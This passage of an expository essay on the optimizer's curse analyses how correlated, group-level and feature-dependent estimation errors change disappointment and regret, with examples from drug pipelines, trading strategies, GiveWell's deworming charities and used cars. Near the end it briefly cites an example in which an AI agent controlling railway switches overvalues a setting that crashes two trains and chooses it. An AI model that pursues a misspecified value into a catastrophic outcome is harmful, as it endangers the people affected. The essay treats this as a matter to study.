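But a lower winning estimate does not guarantee a better choice. Disappointment is the overshoot of the winning estimate above the best true value, plus the regret. The Sudakov–Fernique inequality ranks error patterns only by overshoot. When all options are equally good, there is no regret, so the same ranking holds for disappointment. With two options of different value, less noise in the difference between their estimates always means less regret, but with three options, more noise in the pairwise differences can improve the choice.

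Suppose projects A and B are each worth 1 and project C is worth 0. The analysts value A and B exactly, but their estimate of C has an error with a standard deviation of 2. They pick C whenever its estimate is above 1, which happens 31% of the time. Now suppose the estimate of B gets an independent error of the same size. The difference between the estimates becomes noisier for A and B and for B and C, and its noise stays the same for A and C.

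| | B valued exactly | B valued with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking C | 31% | 22% |
| Expected winning estimate | 1.40 | 2.07 |
| Expected true value of the pick | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Expected disappointment | 0.70 | 1.29 |

The winning estimate rises, as the inequality implies, and so does the disappointment. But the choice gets better, because B's estimate is now high enough to beat C's in some of the cases where C used to win. Nothing is lost when B wins by mistake, because B is as good as A.

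### When the true values are correlated too

So far the true values have been fixed. Before anyone analyses the options, though, those values are uncertain and may well be correlated. If an oil field turns out to be rich, for example, every plan for developing it is worth more. Smith and Winkler observe that positive correlation among the true values makes the optimizer's curse worse, while positive correlation among the estimates makes it milder. The first correlation shrinks the real differences between options, and the second shrinks the noise in comparing them.

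To see this, let the true values have a standard deviation of σ_μ and a correlation of ρ_μ, and let the errors have a standard deviation of σ_ε and a correlation of ρ_ε. Everything is normal, the errors are unrelated to the true values, and neither correlation is negative. A part of the true values that all options share cannot affect the ranking, any more than a shared error can. Two variances are left:

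A = σ_μ² × (1 − ρ_μ), the variance of the real differences

B = σ_ε² × (1 − ρ_ε), the variance of the private errors

These private parts are independent across options, so the earlier formula for options of unequal worth applies, with A and B in place of τ² and σ²:

expected disappointment = e_n × B / √(A + B)

The estimate of the winner is on average e_n × √(A + B) above the average of the pool, and a share A/(A + B) of that lead is real. The truly best option is on average e_n × √A above the pool, so

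expected regret = e_n × (√A − A / √(A + B))

The table applies these formulas to ten options whose true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1.

| Correlation of 0.75 among | Real share of the winner's lead | Expected disappointment | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| Errors only | 80% | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| True values only | 20% | 1.38 | 0.43 |
| Both | 50% | 0.54 | 0.23 |

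When only the true values are correlated, the options differ less in true value but the noise is as large as before, so more of the winner's lead comes from luck. When the true values and the errors are correlated to the same degree, the real share of the lead stays at 50%, and the disappointment halves because the whole lead is half as large. Similar options probably often have both correlations. For example, the value of every plan for an oil field depends on how much oil the field holds, so an error in estimating that amount affects the estimates for all the plans.

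The two middle rows would look identical to someone who saw only the estimates. In both, each estimate has a variance of 2, any two estimates have a correlation of 0.375, and the winner's expected lead over the pool is 1.72. When the errors are correlated, 1.38 of that lead is real and 0.34 is disappointment. When the true values are correlated, 0.34 is real and 1.38 is disappointment. A decision maker who notices that the estimates tend to rise and fall together therefore can't tell whether the curse is mild or severe without a record of outcomes or some knowledge of how the analysts arrived at the estimates.

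Correlated true values have a less consistent effect on regret. They reduce it slightly in the table, from 0.45 to 0.43, but increase it in titotal's example of thirty charity programmes, where the true effects vary twice as much as the errors. With no correlation, the expected disappointment in that example is about 46 lives and the regret about 22. A correlation of 0.75 among the true effects raises these figures to about 72 and 30, while the same correlation among the errors lowers them to about 12 and 6. For a given B, regret is greatest when A is about 0.62 times B. Above that level, making the options more alike increases regret because the additional mistakes outweigh the smaller loss from each one. Below it, making them more alike reduces regret because the options are already so similar that picking the wrong one loses little.

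When the true values are perfectly correlated and equally variable, they all differ from their prior averages by the same amount. If those averages are also equal, all options are worth the same. A is then zero, there is no regret, and the disappointment is σ_ε × √(1 − ρ_ε) × e_n, as for the equally good options above.

An auction for a single item worth the same to every bidder has this structure, with the bidders' estimates in place of the options' estimates. In *Competitive Bidding with Dependent Value Estimates*, Winkler and Brooks (1980) studied how dependence between bidders' errors affects the winner's curse and worked out optimal bidding strategies. In the simplest case, where each bidder naively bids her own estimate, the formula gives the average overpayment directly. Suppose ten companies bid this way for an oil lease, and their errors have a standard deviation of $10 million.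 If the errors are independent, the winner overpays by $15.4 million on average. If the companies all rely on the same seismic survey and their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the average overpayment is $7.7 million. But when the survey is too optimistic, every company bids too much, and the winner can lose far more than that.

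## Errors that follow a group or a feature of the option

Often some options share an error and the rest don't. Suppose a drug company is developing three drugs against target A, a protein in the body, and three more against target B. If its analysts overrate target A's role in the disease, they overestimate every drug aimed at A and none aimed at B. A charity evaluator who is too optimistic about one cause likewise overestimates every charity that works on it. With g_k for the error that all options in group k share, the estimation error is

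ε_i = g_k + e_i

and the gap between an option i in group k and an option j in group l is

V_i − V_j = (μ_i − μ_j) + (g_k − g_l) + (e_i − e_j)

If both options belong to the same group, g cancels just as a common offset would. If they belong to different groups, it stays in the comparison. In this example the analysts overestimate each target A drug by $45 million and make no other errors:

| | Target A drugs | Target B drugs |
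|---|---|---|
| True values ($ million) | 50, 40, 30 | 70, 60, 55 |
| Value estimates ($ million) | 95, 85, 75 | 70, 60, 55 |

The company picks a drug that it values at $95 million. The drug is worth $50 million, and the best target B drug is worth $70 million, so the disappointment is $45 million and the regret is $20 million. If the company can afford three drugs, it picks all three target A drugs, worth $120 million together, instead of three others worth $185 million. Comparing the target A drugs with each other would not reveal the mistake, because the estimates rank them correctly.

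### The effective number of independent options

When options in the same group share errors, a long list of options produces less expected disappointment than it would if the errors were independent. Take 100 equally good options in four groups of 25, where each error has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are all independent, the expected disappointment is 2.51. If all 25 options in each group have the same error, the decision maker is in effect choosing among four independent errors, and the expected disappointment is 1.03.

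For cases in between, suppose that errors within a group have a correlation of 0.8 and that errors in different groups are independent. The group error then has a variance of 0.8, and the private error has a variance of 0.2, or a standard deviation of 0.45. Each group's leading option has the highest of 25 private errors, which averages 1.97 × 0.45 = 0.88. The total errors of the four leaders have a standard deviation of about 0.92, mostly because the group errors differ. The highest of these four errors therefore exceeds their average by about 1.03 × 0.92 = 0.95 in expectation, which brings the expected disappointment to about 0.88 + 0.95 = 1.83.

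About 18 options with independent errors would produce the same disappointment, so 18 is the effective number of independent options here.

| Correlation within a group | Expected disappointment | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2.21 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 1.83 | 18 |
| 0.95 | 1.45 | 8 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 4 |

The effective number stays well above four until the errors within a group are nearly identical, because even a small error specific to each option gives each group 25 chances of a lucky estimate.

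The average correlation isn't enough to calculate the expected disappointment. When the correlation within groups is 0.8, the average over all pairs of the 100 options is 0.19, because most pairs are from different groups. If every pair had a correlation of 0.19, the expected disappointment would be 2.25 instead of 1.83.

Whether group errors raise or lower regret depends on whether the options' true values differ within groups or only between them. If the true values also have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to the groups, raising the within-group error correlation from 0 to 0.8 lowers the expected regret from about 0.73 to about 0.45. Every group contains some very good options, and the decision maker can pick them out more reliably because the group error cancels in comparisons within a group. If all 25 options in a group are worth the same and only the groups differ, the same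 change raises the expected regret from about 0.11 to about 0.27. With independent errors, the highest of the 25 estimates is too high by a similar amount in every group, so the best group usually wins, but a group error shifts all the estimates in a group together and differs from group to group.

### Measuring the effective number in trading strategies

Investment researchers face this problem when they test hundreds of similar trading rules on past prices and keep the best one. López de Prado and Lewis's *Detection of false investment strategies using unsupervised learning methods* (2019) presents a method that clusters strategies to estimate how many effectively uncorrelated trials a researcher has run.

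Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, simulated 500 strategies with no ability to predict returns. Each strategy's score had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1. The simulated researcher picked the score furthest from zero in either direction, because reversing a strategy that reliably loses money would make money. This made the winning scores larger in absolute value than if only high scores could win.

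| 500 strategies without skill | Average winning score |
|---|---|
| Five clusters, identical within each | 1.57 |
| Five clusters, correlation of 0.8 within each | 2.58 |
| All independent | 3.26 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the winner's score is about 2.52, which is what Nikolopoulos found for 50 independent strategies. Counting the clusters would therefore badly underestimate the effect of selection.

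A common formula for the effective number makes a similar mistake. It divides the square of the number of options by the sum of all squared correlations, counting each option's correlation of 1 with itself:

effective number = n² / Σ ρ_ij²

The formula is right when the errors within each group are identical or when all errors are independent. But for the four groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.8, it gives 6 independent options, while the disappointment matches that of 18. The result is too low because squaring the correlations puts most of the weight on the errors the options share, and the winner also benefits from the errors they don't share. In the simulation with five clusters and a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives 7.8, but the winning score is about 40% higher than 7.8 independent options would produce. The gap shrinks to about 11% with 100 clusters.

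The same thing happens when researchers tune a single model. Nikolopoulos tried 400 settings of elastic net, a type of regression, on data with nothing to predict. The formula gives 1.73 independent trials for the 400 settings, but their best score averaged 1.82, compared with about 0.8 for a single trial and 1.90 for ten independent ones. The formula gives 2.93 independent trials for 400 settings of a more flexible method based on decision trees, but their best score averaged 2.56, slightly more than 50 independent trials would produce. On new data, the winners of both searches scored about 0.8, no better than a strategy picked at random.

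The way a researcher uses forecasts can also make errors less correlated. In another simulation, 1,000 sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. When the strategies traded only on forecasts beyond a high threshold, they often traded on different days, so their results were less correlated than the forecasts. The average winning score rose from 1.82 to 2.63. The optimizer's curse therefore depends on the correlation between the final value estimates, which may be lower than the correlation between the inputs.

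More data reduces the disappointment but doesn't necessarily change the effective number. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) studies models that are all scored on the same observations. If the models are equally good and the errors are normal, the winner's average score per observation is too high by an amount proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. Four times as much data therefore halves the disappointment, whatever the correlations are. This applies only to sampling errors. If the estimates for a whole group depend on a wrong assumption, g_k stays the same however many observations are collected.

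### Choices along a continuous scale

A firm that sets a price, a dose or a date has infinitely many options. If the errors in its estimates were independent, the expected disappointment would grow without limit as the firm considered finer and finer steps. In practice, an estimate for 14 March will have nearly the same error as one for 15 March, so the extra options add little to the expected disappointment.

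Suppose a firm can launch a product on any date in the year, and all dates are equally good. Its error follows a single smooth wave over the year:

ε(t) = A cos t + B sin t

Here t is an angle that completes one full circle in a year, and A and B are independent standard normal draws. The error on any given date has a standard deviation of 1. Dates close together have almost the same error, and dates half a year apart have opposite errors. The wave's peak is √(A² + B²), which averages √(π/2), or about 1.25. That is the expected disappointment if the firm can pick any moment of the year.

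| Launch dates considered | Disappointment, errors on one wave | Disappointment, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 12, one per month | 1.24 | 1.63 |
| 365, one per day | 1.25 | 2.94 |
| Every moment of the year | 1.25 | No limit |

The effective number is a little under six, even though the list of dates is infinite. It would be higher if the error had many separate peaks during the year, because the firm would have more chances to find a large overestimate. For smooth errors on a long scale, the effective number depends mainly on the ratio of the scale's length to the distance over which errors stay similar.

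### Shortlists from one overrated group

Many decision makers fund a shortlist instead of a single winner, partly to avoid depending on one estimate. An error shared by a group of options weakens this protection because it can put several of them on the list.

In the example with four groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.8, the highest group error averages 0.65 above the second highest. Within a group, the highest private error averages only 0.47 above the fifth highest. So the fifth-ranked option in the most overrated group will often rank above the best option in any other group, and a shortlist of five will come mostly or entirely from that group.

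Spreading money over options from the same group reduces risk only slightly. The average error of five options picked in advance from one group has a standard deviation of 0.92, compared with 1 for a single option and 0.45 for five options with independent errors.

If the decision maker instead takes the highest estimate from each of the four groups, the expected disappointment falls from 1.83 to 0.88. Every group is represented whether or not its estimates are too high, so the group errors average zero and only selection within groups causes disappointment. The decision maker loses nothing by doing this here because all the options are equally good. If one group were better than the others, taking one option from each would mean giving up some of the better group's best options.

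### GiveWell's deworming charities

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has faced this problem with charities that treat children for parasitic worms. GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2016* (2016) lists seven top charities, four of which support deworming. GiveWell expected Good Ventures, a foundation it works closely with, to give $50 million, and recommended how to divide the money. The table compares each charity's estimated value per dollar with that of giving cash to poor households.

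| Charity | Programme | Estimated value relative to cash | Recommended grant ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deworm the World | Deworming | 10 | 4.5 |
| Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI) | Deworming | 8 | 13.5 |
| Sightsavers | Deworming | 5 | 3.0 |
| END Fund | Deworming | 4 | 5.0 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | Bednets | 4 | 15.1 |
| Malaria Consortium | Preventive malaria drugs | 4 | 5.0 |
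| GiveDirectly | Cash | 1 | 2.5 |

The three highest estimates all belonged to deworming charities, and the four deworming charities together were to receive $26 million, about half the money. Besides these estimates, GiveWell considered how much more money each charity could use and how well it knew the organization, and it allocated at least $2.5 million to every top charity.

The estimates for the four deworming charities rely on mostly the same evidence about long-term benefits. According to Cohen's *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, the main evidence is a single randomized trial in Kenya, which followed children for about 20 years after treatment. The trial suggests that deworming raised their later incomes by about 11%. GiveWell considers this implausibly large and multiplies it by 0.13, which leaves an increase of about 1.4%. If 0.13 is too high or too low, the estimates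 for all four charities are wrong in the same direction.

Suppose the true effect on income were half as large as GiveWell assumed in 2016, and all the value of deworming came from that effect. The four estimates should then have been 5, 4, 2.5 and 2 instead of 10, 8, 5 and 4. The deworming charities would stay in the same order, but only Deworm the World would still rank above the malaria charities. Dividing the $26 million among four organizations protects donors if one is badly run, but not if the trial is misleading.

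GiveWell also assumed in all its deworming estimates that the income gains last for 40 years without shrinking. In *Deworming and decay* (2022), the Happier Lives Institute, a research organization, calculated that the gains in the Kenyan data shrink by about 12% a year. That would cut the total economic benefit by 60% and put nearly all the deworming charities that GiveWell recommended below its bar for funding, which was then ten times as cost-effective as giving cash. The institute later put the reduction in cost-effectiveness at 10% to 30%. GiveWell gave equal weight to the effect declining and to it staying constant, and applied a 10% reduction to its whole deworming analysis.

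Estimates also differ for reasons other than the group error. Before that reduction, GiveWell's estimates for individual deworming programmes ranged from 38.3 times the value of cash, for Deworm the World's programme in Kenya, to −1 times, for an SCI programme on an island of Zanzibar. Some of this range must reflect real differences, since worms are far more common in some places than in others, and some may be private error.

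Deworming charities made up two of GiveWell's four top charities in 2015 and four of nine in 2017 (Cheney, 2017, *2 new organizations make GiveWell's list of top charities*), and four of eight in 2019 (*Deworming tops Givewell 2019 top charities*, 2019). In August 2022, GiveWell removed all four at once (Green, 2022, *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*). It had decided that a top charity should offer a high degree of confidence as well as a high expected impact, and it thought the benefits of deworming were too uncertain to qualify.

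GiveWell said in a statement published by Evidence Action, the organization behind Deworm the World, that its opinion of deworming's cost-effectiveness had not changed. The removal is therefore not evidence that GiveWell had overrated deworming. Nobody knows how large the group error was, or even whether it was positive. But a shared error could matter a lot here, because about half the recommended money depended heavily on one trial.

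### Errors that rise with a feature

Groups have sharp boundaries, but many errors vary gradually with some attribute of the option. Suppose a mining company overestimates the future price of copper by $500 a tonne. It then overestimates a deposit of 100,000 tonnes by $50 million and one of 140,000 tonnes by $70 million. Such an error is a feature-dependent bias. If x_i is the feature, here the number of tonnes, and b is the error per unit of it, then

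ε_i = b·x_i + e_i

V_i − V_j = (μ_i − μ_j) + b(x_i − x_j) + (e_i − e_j)

The $50 million of bias that both deposits share cancels, and the remaining $20 million favours the larger deposit. In every comparison, the bias favours the option with more of the feature if b is positive and the option with less if b is negative. The two oil plans described earlier are another example, where the feature is the share of the oil that each plan extracts. A group error is a special case in which x_i is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everything else.

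How far the bias steers the choice depends on what else separates the options. Suppose true values, features and private errors are all normal, average zero, have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to each other. The estimates then have a variance of 2 + b². On average, each part contributes to the winner's lead in proportion to its variance, so

average feature of the winner = e_n × b / √(2 + b²)

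average true value of the winner = e_n / √(2 + b²)

For ten options this gives the following figures:

| b | Average feature of the winner | Average true value of the winner | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.89 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 3.14 |

A moderate bias changes what kind of option is chosen much more than it changes the value obtained. At b = 0.5, the chosen option has an unusually high x but is worth on average only 6% less than the option that would be chosen without the bias. At b = 2, the decision maker picks options mostly for their x and loses more than 40% of the value.

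### How much disappointment a feature causes

When all options are equally good and there is no private error, the feature alone determines which option wins. If b is positive, the option with the highest x wins, and its error is b × x_max. If b is negative, the option with the lowest x wins, and its error is b × x_min.

Now suppose b varies from decision to decision and averages zero. Its positive values must then balance its negative values, so each side contributes half of the average size of b, written E|b|. The expected disappointment is

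½ E|b| × x_max − ½ E|b| × x_min = E|b| × (x_max − x_min)/2

or the average size of b times half the range of the feature.

For ten features drawn from a standard normal distribution, half the range averages 1.54, the same as e_10, because the lowest draw is on average as far below zero as the highest is above it. If b is also standard normal, its average absolute value is √(2/π), or 0.80, so the expected disappointment is 0.80 × 1.54 = 1.23. Independent noise with the same variance gives an expected disappointment of 1.54, so the error that follows a feature causes only 80% as much.

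The 20% reduction occurs because the size of b varies between decisions. If b were +1 or −1 with equal chance, its variance would still be 1, but its average size would be 1 instead of 0.80, and the expected disappointment would be 1.54, the same as for independent noise. A normal b is often close to zero, so many decisions lead to little disappointment, and its few large values raise the variance more than they raise the average size. Independent noise would show the same reduction if its standard deviation varied between decisions in the same way.

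The spacing of the features also matters, because only the options with the lowest and highest feature values can be chosen. In each row of the next table, ten options have features with mean 0 and variance 1, and b is standard normal.

| Features of the ten options | Half the range | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| Five at −1, five at 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Evenly spaced | 1.57 | 1.25 |
| Nine at −0.33, one at 3 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
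| Eight at 0, one at −2.24, one at 2.24 | 2.24 | 1.78 |

When the options form two equal blocks, the disappointment is about half of what independent noise would cause. When two options are far from the rest in opposite directions, the disappointment is larger than with independent noise of the same average variance. The optimizer always picks one of those two, and the error of the one it picks is more than twice as large as the typical error across the ten options. With only two options, at −1 and 1, the errors are always equal and opposite, the case of perfect negative correlation described earlier.

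### When a fixed bias looks like random noise

In practice b may be a fixed number. For example, a company might overestimate the copper price by the same $500 a tonne for every deposit. In a single choice among freshly drawn options, this fixed error can have exactly the same effect as random noise.

Suppose the features are independent draws from one distribution and have nothing to do with the options' true values. With b fixed, the errors b·x_i are then also independent draws from one distribution and unrelated to true value. That is the definition of independent noise. If x has a standard deviation of σ_x and averages zero, the standard deviation of the noise is |b| × σ_x. Any private error adds its own variance, σ_e²:

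σ² = b²σ_x² + σ_e²

If the features, private errors and true values are all normal, the formula for independent errors and options of unequal worth, e_n × σ² / √(σ² + τ²), applies unchanged. At b = 1, σ² is 2 and τ² is 1, so the expected disappointment is 1.54 × 2/√3 = 1.78, which matches the earlier table. Noise with a variance of 2 and no pattern would produce the same disappointment, the same regret and the same chance of picking the best option.

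If the average of the feature x isn't zero, the bias also includes an offset shared by all the options, equal to b times that average. If deposits average 120,000 tonnes, overestimating the copper price by $500 a tonne adds $60 million to the average estimate and to the disappointment. Only the variation in x around its average adds noise to the choice.

The equivalence depends on the feature being unrelated to true value, and it applies to one decision at a time, so it doesn't cover a company that uses the same wrong copper price repeatedly. The error can also be easier to find than random noise. An analyst who discovered the mistake in the copper price could correct all ten estimates at once, but would have to find ten independent errors one by one.

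## When structured error does more harm than independent noise

In a single choice, a feature-dependent bias has the same effect as independent noise if the feature is unrelated to true value. But the two are often related. Suppose a buyer overrates used cars with fresh paint, and sellers repaint bad cars more often than good ones. Her errors then favour bad cars, and she may do worse on average than if she picked at random. Independent noise can't cause this, however large it is.

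### Why unrelated errors can't do worse than a random pick

Suppose the true values are independent draws with the same average, m, and the errors are unrelated to them. The chosen option is then worth at least as much, on average, as a random pick, which would be worth m.

We can prove this by fixing every error and the true values of all options except option i. Raising option i's true value then raises its estimate and leaves the others unchanged, so option i wins if its true value is above some cutoff and loses otherwise. When it wins, its true value averages at least m. The same argument works for every option and every set of errors, so the winner is worth at least m on average.

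The proof treats the errors as fixed numbers, so they can be biased, differ in size between options or be correlated. A common offset, a group error or a bias that follows an irrelevant feature can make the analysis useless, but the decision maker will still do at least as well on average as by picking at random.

The true values don't have to be independent of each other either. With the errors fixed, option j wins with some probability p_j. A lottery can pick each option with the same probability while ignoring the true values. The winner's estimate is always at least as high as the lottery option's, and both have the same error on average. So the winner's true value is on average at least as high as the lottery option's, which is m.

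With moderate normal noise, the choice is well above this floor, although the top-ranked option in a large pool is unlikely to be the very best one, as the blog post *Why the tails come apart* points out. Noise with more frequent extreme errors can bring the choice back down to the floor. In one model from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the independent noise follows a power law, so enormous errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. As the decision maker becomes more selective, the average true value of the selected options first rises and then falls back to the average of the whole pool.

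### When poor options have noisier estimates

The floor can fail when the errors are related to true value. It can fail just because poor options have noisier estimates, even if the errors don't favour those options on average.

Suppose five options are worth 1 and five are worth −1, so a random pick is worth 0 on average. The analysts value the good options exactly, but their estimates of the poor ones have independent errors with a standard deviation of 4. Each poor option looks better than the good ones 31% of the time, and at least one of the five does 84% of the time. The option with the highest estimate is therefore worth −0.68 on average, even though every estimate is conditionally unbiased. If the same total variance were spread equally across all ten estimates, the decision maker would pick a good option 77% of the time, for an average of 0.55.

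Estimates may be noisier for unfamiliar options. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) models the selection of candidates from two groups, and notes that estimates will be noisier for a group that evaluators have rarely selected before, because there is less data on it. If evaluators avoided those candidates because they were usually worse, the noisier estimates will tend to be for candidates with lower true value.

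Making the errors smaller for good options can also make the choice worse. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (2023), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives an example in which true values have a standard normal distribution. The estimates are exact for options worth more than 1 or less than −1, and have errors of standard deviation 2 for the middling options in between. An option with an exact estimate gets one above 6 only if it is worth more than 6, and only about one option in a billion is. An option worth 0 gets an estimate that high about once in 700 times. Nearly all options with very high estimates are therefore middling. As the threshold rises, their average true value approaches 1, the most that a middling option can be worth. If every option had errors of standard deviation 2, that average would rise without limit.

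Equal variances don't guarantee the floor either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value, but extreme errors are more common among worse options. As the decision maker becomes more selective, the average true value of the selected options falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which true values can't be negative and options of low value tend to have larger positive errors. Stricter selection then drives the average true value of the selected options toward zero, the lowest possible value.

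A single error can do more harm than independent noise if it falls on the worst option. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that controls two railway switches. The four possible settings are worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains crash. The agent values the first three correctly but gives the crash a value of 1, so it chooses the crash. A random setting would be worth 0.5 on average. The average would also be 0.5 if the same error of +1 fell on a random setting, because the agent would always choose that setting.

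Cross and colleagues prove that if no state of the world has the highest possible value, any test that tolerates an error in even one state can let through an agent that would choose the worst outcome. For example, ten switches have 1,024 settings, so a test that guarantees 99.9% agreement is not strict enough, because it still allows an error in one setting.

### The same disappointment with opposite results

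The used cars show how much a feature can matter. Suppose the buyer considers ten cars. Their true values μ and the freshness of their paint x are normal, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is −0.8. She overrates each car by 2x and makes no other errors:

V = μ + 2x

For normal variables that average zero, an option with estimate V has an average true value of V × Cov(μ, V) / Var(V), where Cov is the covariance and Var the variance. The highest of n estimates averages e_n × sd(V), where sd is the standard deviation. Multiplying the two gives

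average true value of the winner = e_n × Cov(μ, V) / sd(V)

For the used cars,

Cov(μ, V) = 1 + 2 × (−0.8) = −0.6

Var(V) = 1 + 4 + 4 × (−0.8) = 1.8

average true value of the winner = 1.54 × (−0.6) / 1.34 = −0.69

A car picked at random would be worth 0 on average. If the errors were independent noise with the same variance of 4, Cov(μ, V) would be 1 and Var(V) would be 5, so the winner would be worth 1.54 / 2.24 = 0.69. Replacing μ with the error ε in the formula gives the expected disappointment.

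| | Error follows the paint | Independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average winning estimate | 2.06 | 3.44 |
| Average true value of the winner | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Expected disappointment | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Expected regret | 2.23 | 0.85 |

A buyer who recorded only her disappointments could not tell these cases apart, because she would also need to know how the cars she bought compare with the ones she turned down. Berman and colleagues treat the winner's curse and regret as separate objectives for a similar reason, and show that the best correction depends on which one the decision maker cares about.

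The next table keeps the error at 2x and varies the correlation between paint and true value.

| Correlation of paint with true value | Average true value of the winner | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.40 | 3.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 2.91 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| −0.25 | 0.38 | 2.69 |
| −0.5 | 0.00 | 2.67 |
| −0.8 | −0.69 | 2.75 |
| −1 | −1.54 | 3.08 |

The winner's true value goes from very good to as bad as possible, while the disappointment hardly changes. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) gives the general condition for normal variables. If the errors have r times the standard deviation of the true values, estimates and true values are negatively correlated whenever the correlation between error and true value is below −1/r. Here r is 2, so the threshold is −0.5.

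Lu and Smits also prove that when someone selects a fixed share of a pool, making every error larger by the same factor never improves the selection, however the errors relate to true value. For example, halving the buyer's errors would raise the average value of her car from −0.69 to 0.49.

This result doesn't cover a buyer who takes every car with an estimate above a fixed threshold. Larger errors can then raise the average value of the cars she takes, even though her mistakes lose her more money. This can happen because the errors make her reject some cars whose true values are just above the threshold, and these are worth less than her average purchase. With independent normal errors, it happens only if more than about 80% of all cars have true values above the threshold.

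### Searching more widely

For large n, e_n grows only like √(2 ln n). If the options are equally good and the noise is independent and normal, the search must therefore grow from ten options to nearly 600 to double the winner's average error. If the options differ in true value, a wider search also finds better ones. But if the estimates are negatively correlated with true value, as with the used cars, a wider search makes the choice worse.

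| Number of cars considered | True value of the winner, independent noise | True value of the winner, error follows the paint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 100 | 1.12 | −1.12 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | −1.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2 | −2.2 |

Choosing among a million cars instead of ten only about triples the average loss, because extreme cars are rare. A designer who can set the feature directly can make it extreme without having to find a rare car. Suppose she can choose any x from −X to X, and the true value is −x²/2, so the best choice is x = 0. She estimates the value as b·x, with b positive, which leaves out the cost of extreme designs. She therefore chooses x = X and loses X²/2. This loss doesn't depend on b, and it quadruples when the limit X doubles.

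The harm would be smaller if her estimate included the cost as well as the bias. The estimate would then be b·x − x²/2, which is highest at x = b. As long as b is below X, she would choose that point and lose b²/2, no matter how far the range extends.

A model can be accurate over most of the range and still lead to the worst choice. In an example from *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026), a treatment's benefit rises steadily with intensity to a peak, then falls to zero at full intensity. Suppose the peak benefit is 100 and occurs at 99% of full intensity. A straight line fitted through zero then predicts a benefit of 99.5 at full intensity. The line's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is less than 6, because the drop affects only 1% of the range. But a decision maker who trusts the line chooses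 full intensity and gets no benefit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a related result for goals with several attributes that compete for limited resources. If the objective omits some attributes and the optimization converges, the omitted attributes end up at their minimum. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post objects that the model assumes every improvement makes something else worse, while some real improvements don't.

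### Measuring again

Averaging k independent estimates of each option reduces the standard deviation of the private error to σ_e/√k, but it leaves b·x unchanged if every estimate overrates fresh paint by the same amount.

Suppose the buyer's estimates contain a private error of variance 4 as well as the error of 2x, so the total error variance is 8. The table compares her with a buyer whose errors also have a variance of 8 but are entirely private.

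| Estimates per car | True value of the winner, all errors private | Disappointment, all errors private | True value of the winner, half the variance from paint | Disappointment, half the variance from paint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 4.10 | −0.38 | 4.09 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.78 | −0.55 | 3.13 |
| 16 | 1.26 | 0.63 | −0.64 | 2.85 |
| 100 | 1.48 | 0.12 | −0.68 | 2.77 |

When the errors are only private, averaging repeated estimates nearly eliminates the disappointment and leads to almost the best possible choice. For the buyer who overrates paint, averaging reduces the disappointment by about a third but makes the choice worse, because it reduces the private errors that had partly masked her bias toward paint.

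New data has the same limitation if the analysts keep using the same model. In the treatment example from Bastani and colleagues, the straight line is fitted to unlimited data, so refitting it to a separate sample would give the same line and the same false prediction.

### Repeating the choice

Over T decisions, the random variation from independent errors grows in proportion to √T, while the effect of a persistent b or a persistent offset grows in proportion to T.

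An error related to true value can do more harm than independent noise even when the estimates are conditionally unbiased. Suppose b is equally likely to be 2 or −2, so a buyer is as likely to be too suspicious of fresh paint as too fond of it, which makes the estimates conditionally unbiased. The chosen car is worth −0.69 on average if b is 2 and 1.40 if b is −2. The overall average is 0.35, about half of what independent noise with the same variance would give.

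Now suppose a dealer makes 100 such choices. If a different buyer makes each one, with a new draw of b, the cars' expected total value is about 35, with a standard deviation of about 13. The total is negative less than 1% of the time. If one buyer makes all the choices with the same b, the total is close to either −69 or 140. The expected total is still about 35, but half the time the dealer would have done better to pick cars at random.

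### Averaging over similar options

When repeated estimates of an option all contain the same error, estimates of similar options may still help. *Submodular Optimization under Noise* (Hassidim and Singer, 2016) studies when they do. The problem is to pick k of n items when the value function is submodular, meaning that each item adds less value the more items have already been picked, as when a new shop shares customers with existing ones. If the value of every set of items is known exactly, adding the item that increases the total value most at each step achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

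In the noisy version, each set has its own independent random error. Estimating the same set again gives the same answer, so repetition doesn't reduce the error. Adding the apparently best item at each step can fail badly. But Hassidim and Singer found algorithms that, with high probability, come arbitrarily close to 63% of the best value when k is more than 2 and there are enough items. When choosing a single item, no algorithm can guarantee much more than half the best value.

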